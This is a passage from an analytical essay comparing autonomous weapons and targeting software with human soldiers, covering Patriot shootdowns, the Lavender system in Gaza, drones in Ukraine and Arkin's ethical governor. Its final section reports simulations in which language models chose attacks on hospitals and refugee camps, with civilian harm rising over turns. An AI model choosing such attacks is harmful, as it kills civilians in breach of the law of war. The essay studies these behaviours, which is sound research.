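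The captain of a nearby American frigate, USS Sides, followed the same flight and correctly judged that it was no threat. The large displays on the Vincennes did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so an operator had to compare successive altitude readings in the middle of a battle. A clearer display might have saved the airliner while leaving the decision to the Vincennes's captain.

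### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, American forces used drones to follow a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul for about eight hours before firing a missile at it. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

Three days earlier, a suicide bomber from the Afghan branch of Islamic State had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Intelligence reports warned of another attack and mentioned a white Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. Ahmadi's stop at a building that analysts associated with Islamic State seemed to confirm their suspicion. So did the containers, probably of water, that he and his colleagues loaded into the car.

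Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, found no violation of the law of war. He attributed the strike to execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The video showed a child at the site two minutes before the strike, though Said thought this was easy to miss. *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Marguiles, 2025) notes that Said also found that the lack of high-resolution video had played a role. The military held nobody accountable, according to PBS NewsHour's *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes*.

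The drone crews were in no danger and could watch from the air for hours, so they had two of the advantages Arkin expects of robots. They still felt pressed for time, because they believed the car was about to attack troops at the airport. Above all, they interpreted what they saw to fit what they expected, much as the crew of the Vincennes did.

Lewis and Ilachinski examined the strike and concluded that AI might have helped to prevent it. They propose tools such as software that gives a crew reason to stop by alerting them when more people appear near a target, or when they have lost track of one vehicle and begun to follow another. An autonomous weapon would not necessarily have done better than the crew. If commanders had programmed it to attack a white Corolla that stopped at that building, the attack would have rested on the same bad intelligence, and perfect recognition of cars would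 not have corrected the error.

### People who saw clearly and killed anyway

In May 2025 the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine reported that since July 2024 Russian short-range drones had killed almost 150 civilians and injured hundreds more in and around Kherson, a Ukrainian city across the Dnipro river from Russian-held territory. Mistaken identity does not explain these attacks. The operators used live video to follow people on foot, on bicycles and in cars, then dropped explosives on them or flew the drones into them, and they also attacked ambulances.

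The commission interviewed residents and examined hundreds of videos, many of them from Russian Telegram channels. It concluded that the operators had deliberately attacked civilians to spread terror, and that the killings amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. The operators could already see whom they were attacking, so better cameras would not have saved these people.

These operators were presumably as capable as anyone of understanding why a stranger's life matters. That ability did not restrain them, and it may even have helped them, because someone who hunts cyclists to terrify a city has to understand what death means to the people who live there.

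Some people take part in a killing while knowing that it is wrong. In April 2006, in Hamdania, Iraq, US Marines pulled Hashim Awad, a disabled man of 54, from his home, shot him by the side of the road, and planted a rifle and a shovel on him. One of the Marines involved seems to have understood what he should have done. The ACLU's *Naval Criminal Investigative Demand (NCIS) Documents* quotes a letter in which he told his family that he had failed at "standing up for what is right".

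Critics of autonomous weapons therefore cannot assume that a being with moral understanding will show restraint. Arkin can fairly say that a robot would not kill out of hatred or go along with its comrades. But the Kherson attacks were organised and lasted for months, so anger alone does not explain them. A commander who wanted to terrorise a city could program autonomous drones to attack everyone they detected outdoors, with no operator who could refuse. Arkin's restraints would protect civilians only if the army chose to install them.

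### Soldiers who held their fire

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked on the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, describes a case of restraint in his book *Army of None* (2018). In 2004 his sniper team was watching from a mountainside near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan when a girl of five or six approached with some goats. She walked slowly around the team, looking at them, and they heard what they later took to be her radio. They concluded she had been scouting for fighters. Fighters arrived soon after she left, and the team had to fight them.

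When the soldiers later discussed what they should have done, nobody suggested shooting her. Yet Scharre believes the law of war would have permitted it. A civilian of any age who reports soldiers' positions to the enemy takes a direct part in hostilities. He concludes that a robot programmed to follow the law perfectly would have killed her.

Scharre's team knew that the girl was putting their lives at risk, but they also understood that she was a small child whom adults had probably sent. They treated this as a decisive reason to spare her.

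Scharre's team had no rule against attacking young children and did not need one, but such a rule could have produced the same result. An army can adopt rules stricter than the law, and it might forbid its robots to attack any child who looks younger than ten. A robot with good software might obey more consistently than frightened soldiers would. But someone would have to think of the case in advance and decide on the exceptions, such as whether the rule still applies when a child is carrying a bomb towards a crowd. Enemies who learned of the rule would also have a reason to send more children.

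George Orwell's example is harder to turn into a rule. During the Spanish Civil War, he went out to shoot at Fascist soldiers near Huesca. One of them jumped from a trench and ran along the top of it in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot. He had come to shoot at "Fascists", he wrote, but a man in that position is "visibly a fellow-creature, similar to yourself". He admitted that he was also a poor shot and was thinking mainly about getting back to his own trench, so the trousers were only part of the reason.

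The philosopher Michael Walzer discusses this episode and several like it in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He points out that the man was still a lawful target. The man had not surrendered, was not wounded, and might have been firing at Orwell's friends an hour later. Orwell knew all this, but he also understood that the "Fascist" was a person much like himself, which gave him a reason not to shoot that the law does not recognise.

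A rule against shooting men who are holding up their trousers would be absurd, and it would not cover the next man, who might be bathing or smoking a cigarette. A broader rule against shooting any soldier who poses no immediate threat would cover all of them, but it would also forbid most ambushes and much ordinary warfare. Orwell said only that one does not feel like shooting at such a man, and he did not think he had been following a rule.

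This kind of understanding is also unreliable. Walzer recounts that the poet Robert Graves, an officer in the First World War, had a bathing German in his sights but disliked the idea of shooting a naked man. He handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the German.

It is hard to say how common such restraint is. Arkin cites the American military historian S.L.A. Marshall, who reported that only 15% of the Second World War infantrymen he interviewed had fired at enemy positions, although 80% had the chance. Later historians have doubted that Marshall collected the evidence for this figure. Even if he was right, the men who did not fire may have been frightened or unable to see anyone, rather than merciful.

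### Which soldiers would a machine have to beat?

The human benchmark varies with the force, the task, the orders and the conditions. A single figure for "human soldiers" would average a rested sniper with an exhausted platoon, and an army that punishes the murder of civilians with one that organises it. Killing fewer civilians than the drone operators in Kherson would be a low standard for an autonomous weapon.

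Orders alone can greatly reduce civilian deaths. International forces caused 39% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan in 2008 but 9% in 2012, after major reforms by American forces, according to the United States Institute of Peace. Their share would also fall if the other side killed more people, so the drop by itself does not show how much the reforms achieved. But CNA also concludes that new procedures reduced civilian casualties, without apparent harm to the mission. For instance, planners studied normal civilian life in an area before an operation, which left soldiers with fewer decisions to make under pressure.

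An invented example shows why the choice of benchmark matters. Suppose soldiers make 1,000 decisions about whether to fire. Rested soldiers make 800 of them and wrongly kill someone in 1% of cases, while exhausted soldiers make the other 200 and wrongly kill someone in 11%. That gives 8 + 22 = 30 expected wrongful killings, or 3% of decisions. A weapon that wrongly kills someone in 2% of cases would do better than this average but have twice the error rate of the rested soldiers.

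| Who makes the 1,000 decisions | Expected wrongful killings |
|---|---|
| Rested and exhausted soldiers, as now | 30 |
| The weapon, in every case | 20 |
| Rested soldiers, with the weapon in place of exhausted ones | 12 |
| Rested soldiers only | 10 |

The weapon meets Arkin's standard because it outperforms the soldiers who are actually there. But the army could save more lives by using it selectively, and still more by relieving tired soldiers. Armies cannot always relieve them, especially during a firefight like the one Ramos describes, and the weapon might then be the best choice available.

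CNA recommends that states compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit people by mistake. If autonomous weapons did so less often, CNA adds, using them might count as one of the feasible precautions the law requires attackers to take to protect civilians. That comparison would cover mistakes like the Kabul strike, but not deliberate attacks like those in Kherson.

Scoring soldiers and machines on how accurately they attacked lawful targets and spared everyone else would also lower soldiers' scores for sparing people they could lawfully have killed. As Scharre understood the law, the Afghan girl was a legitimate target, and the man with the trousers was one too. Scharre's team and Orwell would each have lost a mark for sparing them.

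## What is the record of machines that have selected targets?

No armed force has published an error rate for an autonomous weapon, so nobody outside the military can say whether these weapons attack the wrong people more or less often than soldiers do. But journalists and official investigators have documented several cases in which software classified or selected a target. How much people decided in these cases ranged from a great deal to almost nothing.

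### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software tracks objects on radar, classifies them partly by how they fly, and guides missiles to intercept them. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only after an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who first worked on the Patriot in the 1970s, explains that the Army came to rely on automatic mode because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to take part in every step.

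During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how the mistake happened:

1. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have.
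2. The battery sent an electronic query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, probably because its transponder had lost power without the crew knowing. A second, unencrypted code might have identified it, but the battery did not have that code loaded.
3. A symbol on the operators' screen showed a missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

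People therefore made the final decision, but nearly everything they knew about the object came from the software. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The British inquiry also lists "autonomous" operation as a contributing factor, meaning that the battery had only a weak link to its headquarters because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The American inquiry found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

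After this, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so they could not fire. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley believes the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that a battery in automatic mode would then fire at once. The interceptor flew towards the false track, detected a US Navy F/A-18 with its own seeker, and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

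This is probably the best-documented case of an autonomous weapon killing the wrong person. The software selected the target, and someone who did not mean to attack yet gave the order that released the missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the official inquiry found that two batteries had misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but its published summary gave no further detail. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer, who could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this was unfair because the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do.

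Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that a series of earlier tests had shown Patriot's software misclassifying aircraft and missiles. The Army had been slow to respond, and had neither fully corrected the fault nor taught operators about it.

### Why 18% is misleading

American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% were wrongful shootdowns. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of those missiles, which people could not have intercepted by hand, caused damage or casualties.

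The 18% depends heavily on how many missiles Iraq fired, even if the software's ability to recognise friendly aircraft stays the same. If Iraq had fired 90 and the batteries had made the same two mistakes, the rate would have been 2 in 92, or about 2%. If Iraq had fired none, the rate with the same two mistakes would have been 100%.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the Patriots shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. The Defense Science Board adds that about 60 Patriot units were watching the sky, so there were possibly millions of chances for one of them to misclassify a friendly aircraft. Because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles, even a tiny chance of error can make a large share of the alarms false. Accurate software can likewise flag mostly civilians in a town with few combatants.

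Both rates are correct, but a pilot planning a flight would want to know the one in 20,500, while an operator deciding whether to believe an alarm would care more about the 18%. Eleven engagements are too few to estimate the 18% well. If the engagements were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 52%. After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire on their own, and they launched nothing more in that war, so the sample stopped growing.

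There is no human rate to compare with either figure. People do make this kind of mistake. During the same invasion, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery that he or she mistook for an enemy one. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg misidentified an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and shot it down, as The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports. But two incidents are not enough to calculate a rate, and the Gettysburg's crew also relied on the ship's computers.

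### How Lavender marked people

Lavender, the Israeli system used in Gaza, is not an autonomous weapon, because officers approved the strikes. It is relevant here because journalists have reported an error rate for it, in *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. The sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets.

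On their account, the army fed the software data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and the software learned which features they shared. It then looked for those features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Anyone rated above a threshold became a potential target.

In a book about a similar system, the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gave examples of suspicious features, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. One of Abraham's sources pointed out that Palestinians change phones all the time in war. Civilians who flee bombing also move house, so if Lavender used such features, this could be a serious case of distribution shift.

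People set the rating threshold and changed it. A senior officer, identified as B., said the army attacked people with lower ratings on days when there were too few targets. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand. They judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved general use of the list. The 90% figure is more informative than overall accuracy because it covers only people the software had marked. If the same rate held for all 37,000 marked people, about 3,700 were marked wrongly.

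There are several reasons to doubt that it held:

- Lowering the threshold would normally bring in more people who were not militants, so a check made at one threshold says little about another.
- A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data included civil defence workers. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition of a Hamas operative, they would have counted some civilians as correct results.
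- B. said that most of the mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. The army could be right that the original owner was a militant and still bomb the wrong man.

The sample also says nothing about how often people err, because the staff's own judgements served as the correct answers.

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, a rate at which one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. He said he checked only that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks, and that he had "zero added value as a human" apart from being a stamp of approval. His check could catch women the software had marked by mistake, but not male civilians such as bakers or teachers.

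The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes nearly all of this. It denied to the Guardian that it uses any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one. In a fuller statement, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) described Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence. It said that being in the database is never enough to make someone a target, that an analyst must examine each case independently, and that a commander decides whether to strike.

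These accounts cannot both be right about how officers worked, though written rules can require a careful review that officers skip under pressure. The denial that the army uses predictive software is harder to accept. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by how closely they resemble known militants. He said his team ranked the results and chose a threshold, but stressed that people made the final decisions.

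RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully assess the claims about the error rate and review times unless the military opens its systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which supports the general concern but does not confirm the 10% error rate.

### Software errors and human policy

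Even if Lavender had never marked the wrong person, the strikes would have killed many civilians. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, where it had previously accepted none. For some senior commanders it accepted more than 100. B. recalled that the limit for junior militants was 15 in the first week, then fell to five, then rose again. Officers often bombed the men at home at night, when their families were there, and used unguided bombs for junior targets because guided ones were expensive.

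The IDF replied that commanders weigh the expected civilian harm separately for each strike, that most of its munitions are precision-guided, and that it has no policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

Civilians can die because the software marks them by mistake or because the army accepts bystander deaths when it bombs a target. Suppose the software marks 100 men, ten of them civilians, and the army bombs them all. If the army accepts up to 15 bystander deaths per target, it could kill up to 1,500 bystanders as well as the ten civilians marked by mistake. With perfect software, it would bomb only the 90 militants but could still kill up to 1,350 bystanders. The table gives the most civilians the army could kill within its own limit, not an estimate of how many died.

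| Civilian deaths accepted per target | Maximum with ten men wrongly marked | Maximum with perfect software |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1,510 | 1,350 |
| 5 | 510 | 450 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 |

Perfecting the software while keeping the limit at 15 would lower the maximum by about 11%, whereas lowering the limit to five without improving the software would lower it by about 66%.

David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, "it's because human beings have the wrong rules". He is right about the limits on civilian deaths, but marking a man because he has someone else's old phone is an error in the system, whatever the rules are.

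According to Abraham, the army first decided to treat every member of Hamas's armed wing as a target, whatever his rank, and then turned to automation because officers could not investigate tens of thousands of people one by one. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that accuracy does not amount to restraint, because better targeting allowed far more attacks. The army said it had struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. That total includes buildings as well as people, and tools other than Lavender helped find them. Even so, an increase on that scale could outweigh a large gain in accuracy.

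B. defended Lavender with an argument close to Arkin's, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He added, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." If so, the software may have prevented some revenge killings, but it also made it easier for officers to approve killings they might otherwise have hesitated over.

### The drones near Bakhmut

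In Ukraine, software has reportedly chosen targets without human review. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (10 June 2026) is the original report of the test, which took place two years earlier. Its source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who spoke to the magazine at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

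Kokhanovskyy said the operators sent ten quadcopters to the front line in what he called Terminator mode, with no link to a pilot and no video. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed", and reports that his company has not repeated the trial. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that at least two Russian soldiers died.

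If he is right, these were fully autonomous weapons, since people chose the area and the software selected whom to attack within it. But he supplies drone technology and has a commercial interest in the story. In August, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still qualified its account with "if confirmed". Since the drones sent back no video, the death count must have come from another source.

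Even if every detail were confirmed, the test would reveal little about how well software distinguishes soldiers from civilians, because the drones were set to attack everything they saw. The operators made that distinction themselves by choosing an area where they expected to find only Russian soldiers. The drones would presumably also have attacked a soldier who was trying to surrender. In this respect they resembled the land mines that Luckey criticised, although the drones could fly to their targets.

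### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

There is better evidence about the Russian attack that killed three civilians in July 2026, because investigators could examine the drone. The main account is a New York Times investigation published on 24 August. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who summarises it, writes that forensic analysis found no link to a human operator and that the drone steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. The drone failed to clear a building and exploded near civilians who were sheltering.

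The summaries of the investigation differ slightly about who chose the target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, while Digital Trends writes that the software chose what to hit there. Both could be true if the operators chose the kind of target and the software chose the specific one. Either way, the evidence indicates that nobody was controlling the drone when it attacked.

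The deaths do not seem to have resulted from a false positive, since neither account suggests that the software mistook the civilians for a target. The drone hit the wrong place because it flew badly. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would call this a practical mistake, which better flying software might prevent. Before the launch, people had already answered the separate question of whether the station was a lawful target.

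### Who holds the missing figures

No published case supplies even the basic figures for a comparison with soldiers.

| Case | Wrongful attacks | Total attacks | Human error rate for the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | 2 | 11 | Not published |
| Lavender | About 10% of people marked, in one sample | Not published | Not published |
| Drones near Bakhmut | Unknown | One test with ten drones | Not published |
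| Drone in Zaporizhzhia | One known, with three civilians killed | Not published | Not published |

The US military has the fullest Patriot records, but the complete Defense Science Board report and the Army's inquiry are secret. Even the short public summary on the F/A-18 took more than 20 months to appear, according to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

The Israeli military could do the most to fill this gap. It presumably has the sample behind the 90% figure, the ratings at each threshold and the records of who approved each strike. Abraham reports that before the war, officers cross-checked the evidence on each human target in a long process. The army has published neither that process's error rate nor Lavender's, but it could compare the two by having independent investigators examine a sample of cases from each.

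In Ukraine, the armed forces on both sides and their suppliers know how many such drones they have launched. The number is probably growing, since Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones there are increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming cuts off the operator. But jamming can also cut off the video that would show whom a drone attacked, and the explosion may destroy anything stored on board, so the information needed to calculate an error rate may not exist for some of these attacks.

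## Can an algorithm judge what a situation calls for?

No one has shown that an algorithm can judge what a situation calls for in war, but there is no proof that such judgment is impossible for an algorithm. Formulas often predict at least as well as experts do, and in early 2026 the best language models' answers complied with the law of war in most of the written scenarios that researchers gave them. But they also recommended some unlawful attacks, and a written scenario supplies much of the information that a weapon would have to get from its own sensors.

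### The argument that morality cannot be written down

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that no amount of engineering will solve the problem, because moral judgement cannot be reduced to rules. The legal philosopher John Danaher sets out their argument in *Should we stop killer robots* (2015). In outline, it runs:

1. An autonomous weapon could exercise moral judgement only if people could codify that judgement, meaning write it out as a complete set of rules.
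2. People cannot codify moral judgement.
3. Therefore an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

Premise 2 draws on the philosopher John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code was, cases would turn up in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Adding an exception doesn't help, because the exception is another rule and will have exceptions of its own. In McDowell's view, a good person recognises such cases through a trained sensitivity to what matters, which no list of rules can supply.

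Jonathan Dancy goes further and doubts that moral judgement needs general principles at all. He argues that a fact can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another. The fact that a man is running towards a soldier may be a reason to shoot him if he is attacking and a reason to help him if he is fleeing. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, argued that a computer has to follow explicit instructions, and that these could never capture the tacit knowledge behind human skill.

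Suppose a programmer tries to protect surrendering soldiers with a rule against attacking anyone with raised hands. One soldier has a broken arm and can raise only the other. Another raises both hands but is holding a grenade. A third waves a white cloth while the men beside him keep firing. The programmer can add a clause for each case, but only after thinking of it. An infantryman who has never heard of these cases can often tell whether each man has given up.

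Soldiers can apply rules mechanically too. According to US military logs that WikiLeaks published in 2010, an Apache helicopter crew in Iraq reported in February 2007 that two men they were pursuing wanted to surrender. A military lawyer advised that nobody can surrender to an aircraft and that the men were still valid targets, and the crew killed them. The advice had a practical basis, since a helicopter crew cannot easily take prisoners, but the lawyer seems to have made the kind of mistake McDowell described.

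Proportionality is even harder to codify because the law doesn't specify how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify. Three expected deaths might be excessive if the target is a parked lorry, but not if it is a rocket launcher about to fire on a city. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser add that even philosophers who believe in moral rules usually accept that it takes judgement to see when a rule applies. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on Dancy's more radical view.

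### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" is the kind of system this argument seems to rule out. It is a separate piece of software that checks each attack before the weapon can fire. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) describe the design in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*. Slightly simplified, it works as follows:

1. Other software describes the situation, including the type of target, its location and what is nearby.
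2. The governor compares this description with prohibitions taken from the law of war and the army's rules of engagement. If the attack would break any of them, the governor blocks it.
3. The governor checks that the weapon's orders require the attack. If they don't, it blocks the attack.
4. It estimates the civilian harm from different weapons and aiming points, and looks for the option that would destroy the target with the least harm. If even that option would do more harm than the target's military importance allows, it blocks the attack.

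One of their simulations was based on a real event in 2006, when an American drone filmed about 190 suspected Taliban fighters standing in rows at a funeral in Afghanistan. American forces held their fire because their rules barred attacks on cemeteries, and the governor does the same in the simulation. An angry soldier might have found the opportunity hard to resist, so this is a fair example of what a coded rule can achieve.

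The argument against codification applies most clearly to the information the governor receives. The governor does not recognise a cemetery or a surrender for itself, so if the description in step 1 leaves out a man's raised hands, the governor can approve the attack without breaking any of its rules. The prohibitions also need exceptions, since fighters who fire mortars from among the graves can lose the protection the cemetery gave them.

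In step 4, someone has to decide how many civilian deaths each level of military importance allows. People make the moral judgement when they set these limits, and the software only compares numbers. The Israeli army reportedly changed its limit on bystander deaths in Gaza within weeks, and a governor could have enforced each new limit perfectly.

*The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay published by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), offers a reply. It points out that commanders themselves have little objective basis for judging what is "excessive", other than examples and legal precedents. Programmers could put the same precedents in a database, and people could review the machine's decisions afterwards, much as they review a commander's. ICRAC campaigns against autonomous weapons, and the essay's author wants to ban them for other reasons, so this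 concession is more credible than it would be from a manufacturer.

But a database of precedents doesn't remove the need for judgement, because someone or something must still decide which past case the new one resembles. Courts have also ruled on few such cases. MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, goes further than the ICRAC essay, arguing that the values behind the rule of law require us to automate it. Consistency is plausibly one of those values, and a machine could be more consistent than a series of tired officers, but it could also repeat the Apache lawyer's mistake in every similar case.

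### Do systems that learn from examples escape the argument?

Danaher mainly objects that Purves, Jenkins and Strawser overlook machine learning. Instead of writing a rule about surrender, programmers can give the software thousands of examples that people have labelled "surrendering" or "not surrendering", and the software adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Premise 1 then looks false, because nobody has had to codify anything.

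A defender of the argument could answer that the trained software is a code, since it is a very long list of numbers that a computer applies mechanically. That is true, but it gives "codify" a different meaning. McDowell's argument makes it plausible that nobody could state a complete set of moral rules in words. It doesn't follow that no mechanical procedure could give the right answers. Software can recognise faces, for example, even though nobody can state the rules by which they recognise a friend's face.

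Purves, Jenkins and Strawser need the stronger conclusion. They support it partly by suggesting that moral judgement may require consciousness or practical wisdom, which they believe no computer could have. They concede that they could be wrong, but say that if they are right, their objection will hold for every future machine. Danaher thinks their argument rests on very uncertain metaphysics. The military lawyers Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) similarly complained in *Out of the Loop* that critics of autonomous weapons often rely on unfounded assumptions about what the weapons will be like.

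Dreyfus recognised that neural networks, which learn from examples, changed his argument. He came to worry instead that a network might learn a different pattern from the one its trainers intended. In 1992 he and his brother Stuart told the story of a network that seemed to detect tanks in photographs of a forest but had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, because the photographs with tanks and those without had been taken in different weather. Nobody has traced the original experiment, so the story may be a legend, but trained software does make this kind of mistake. A weapon trained on pictures of surrendering soldiers might learn to recognise one army's uniform.

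Experts may also disagree about the right labels. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, faced this problem when it set out to build software for such disputed decisions. Matt Turek, who managed the programme, said in DARPA's announcement (2022) that developers usually test AI against answers that people agree are right, which is impossible when there is no agreed answer. The developers of a driverless car can check whether the object in the road was a pedestrian, but nobody can check in the same way whether 15 civilian deaths were excessive. If officers disagree, software trained on their answers will learn some mixture of their views, and its test score will measure how well it imitates the officers.

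### When formulas beat experts

Psychologists were comparing expert judgement with formulas long before modern AI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies on questions such as which students would succeed and which prisoners would reoffend. Simple formulas usually predicted at least as well as trained professionals.

Later research supported him. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two did about equally well. Formulas had an advantage even over highly experienced experts.

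Meehl also described when a person should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would ignore the formula, because it doesn't take the injury into account. The broken leg is a statistical counterpart to McDowell's exception. Scharre's team and Orwell arguably saw moral equivalents of the broken leg when they spared people they could lawfully have shot.

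Experts see too many exceptions to a formula. Dawes, Faust and Meehl reported in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that when experts are free to overrule a formula, they make more wrong corrections than right ones. Suppose that software classifies 1,000 people as combatants or civilians and gets 50 of them wrong. If a soldier overrules it 60 times, correcting 20 mistakes and creating 40 new ones, the number of errors rises from 50 to 70.

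The result depends on which way the soldier can overrule the algorithm. If he can only cancel attacks, his 20 good corrections spare civilians and his 40 bad ones let combatants escape. There are still 70 errors, but 20 fewer civilians are attacked. The civilians would probably welcome that exchange, but the soldiers who later have to fight those 40 combatants might not.

These studies support using formulas for factual questions, such as how likely a family is to be in a house. Researchers could usually check later whether each prediction had come true, and the formulas were typically based on similar past cases. An army could meet both conditions for some military questions, but not for proportionality, because no later event shows whether the expected harm was excessive. Past cases can also be a poor guide when new cases differ from them.

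### Tests on the law of war

Researchers have recently tested language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on the law of war. Armies are more likely to use these models to advise commanders than to aim drones. But the models learned from examples and can respond to situations that no programmer anticipated, so the tests are directly relevant to whether software needs a written rule for every case.

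The easiest test is whether a model can identify the correct rule. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on the American military's law of war, rules of engagement and ethics regulations. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 did best, with 95.4%, and the weakest model scored 81.1%. Guessing among the three options for each question would score about 33%. Even the stronger models did less well on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees.

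One question is about what mainly constrains an attack that is likely to kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is the rule of proportionality and a duty to take feasible precautions. A model can choose this answer without deciding whether 15 deaths would be excessive. Another question is about the paperwork for senior officers' financial disclosures. A high score shows that a model knows the rules, which is necessary for applying them, but applying them is much harder.

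Models are also good at recognising plainly unlawful requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers gave eight models 322 prompts requesting violations of the law of war, such as advice on attacking civilians. Most models refused more than 90% of the prompts, and GPT-4o was among those that refused more than 98%.

GPT-4o did much worse when it had to choose targets itself. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) simulated 90 conflicts, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. In each simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each turn, a country could choose up to three of 30 actions, including negotiation and attacks on military, dual-use and civilian targets. The civilian targets included a hospital and a refugee camp.

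LLaMA 3.1 attacked at least one civilian target in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in about a sixth. LLaMA averaged 3.47 such attacks per simulation, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 0.90. The models also chose attacks expected to do more civilian harm as the conflicts went on. The expected deaths per attack on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

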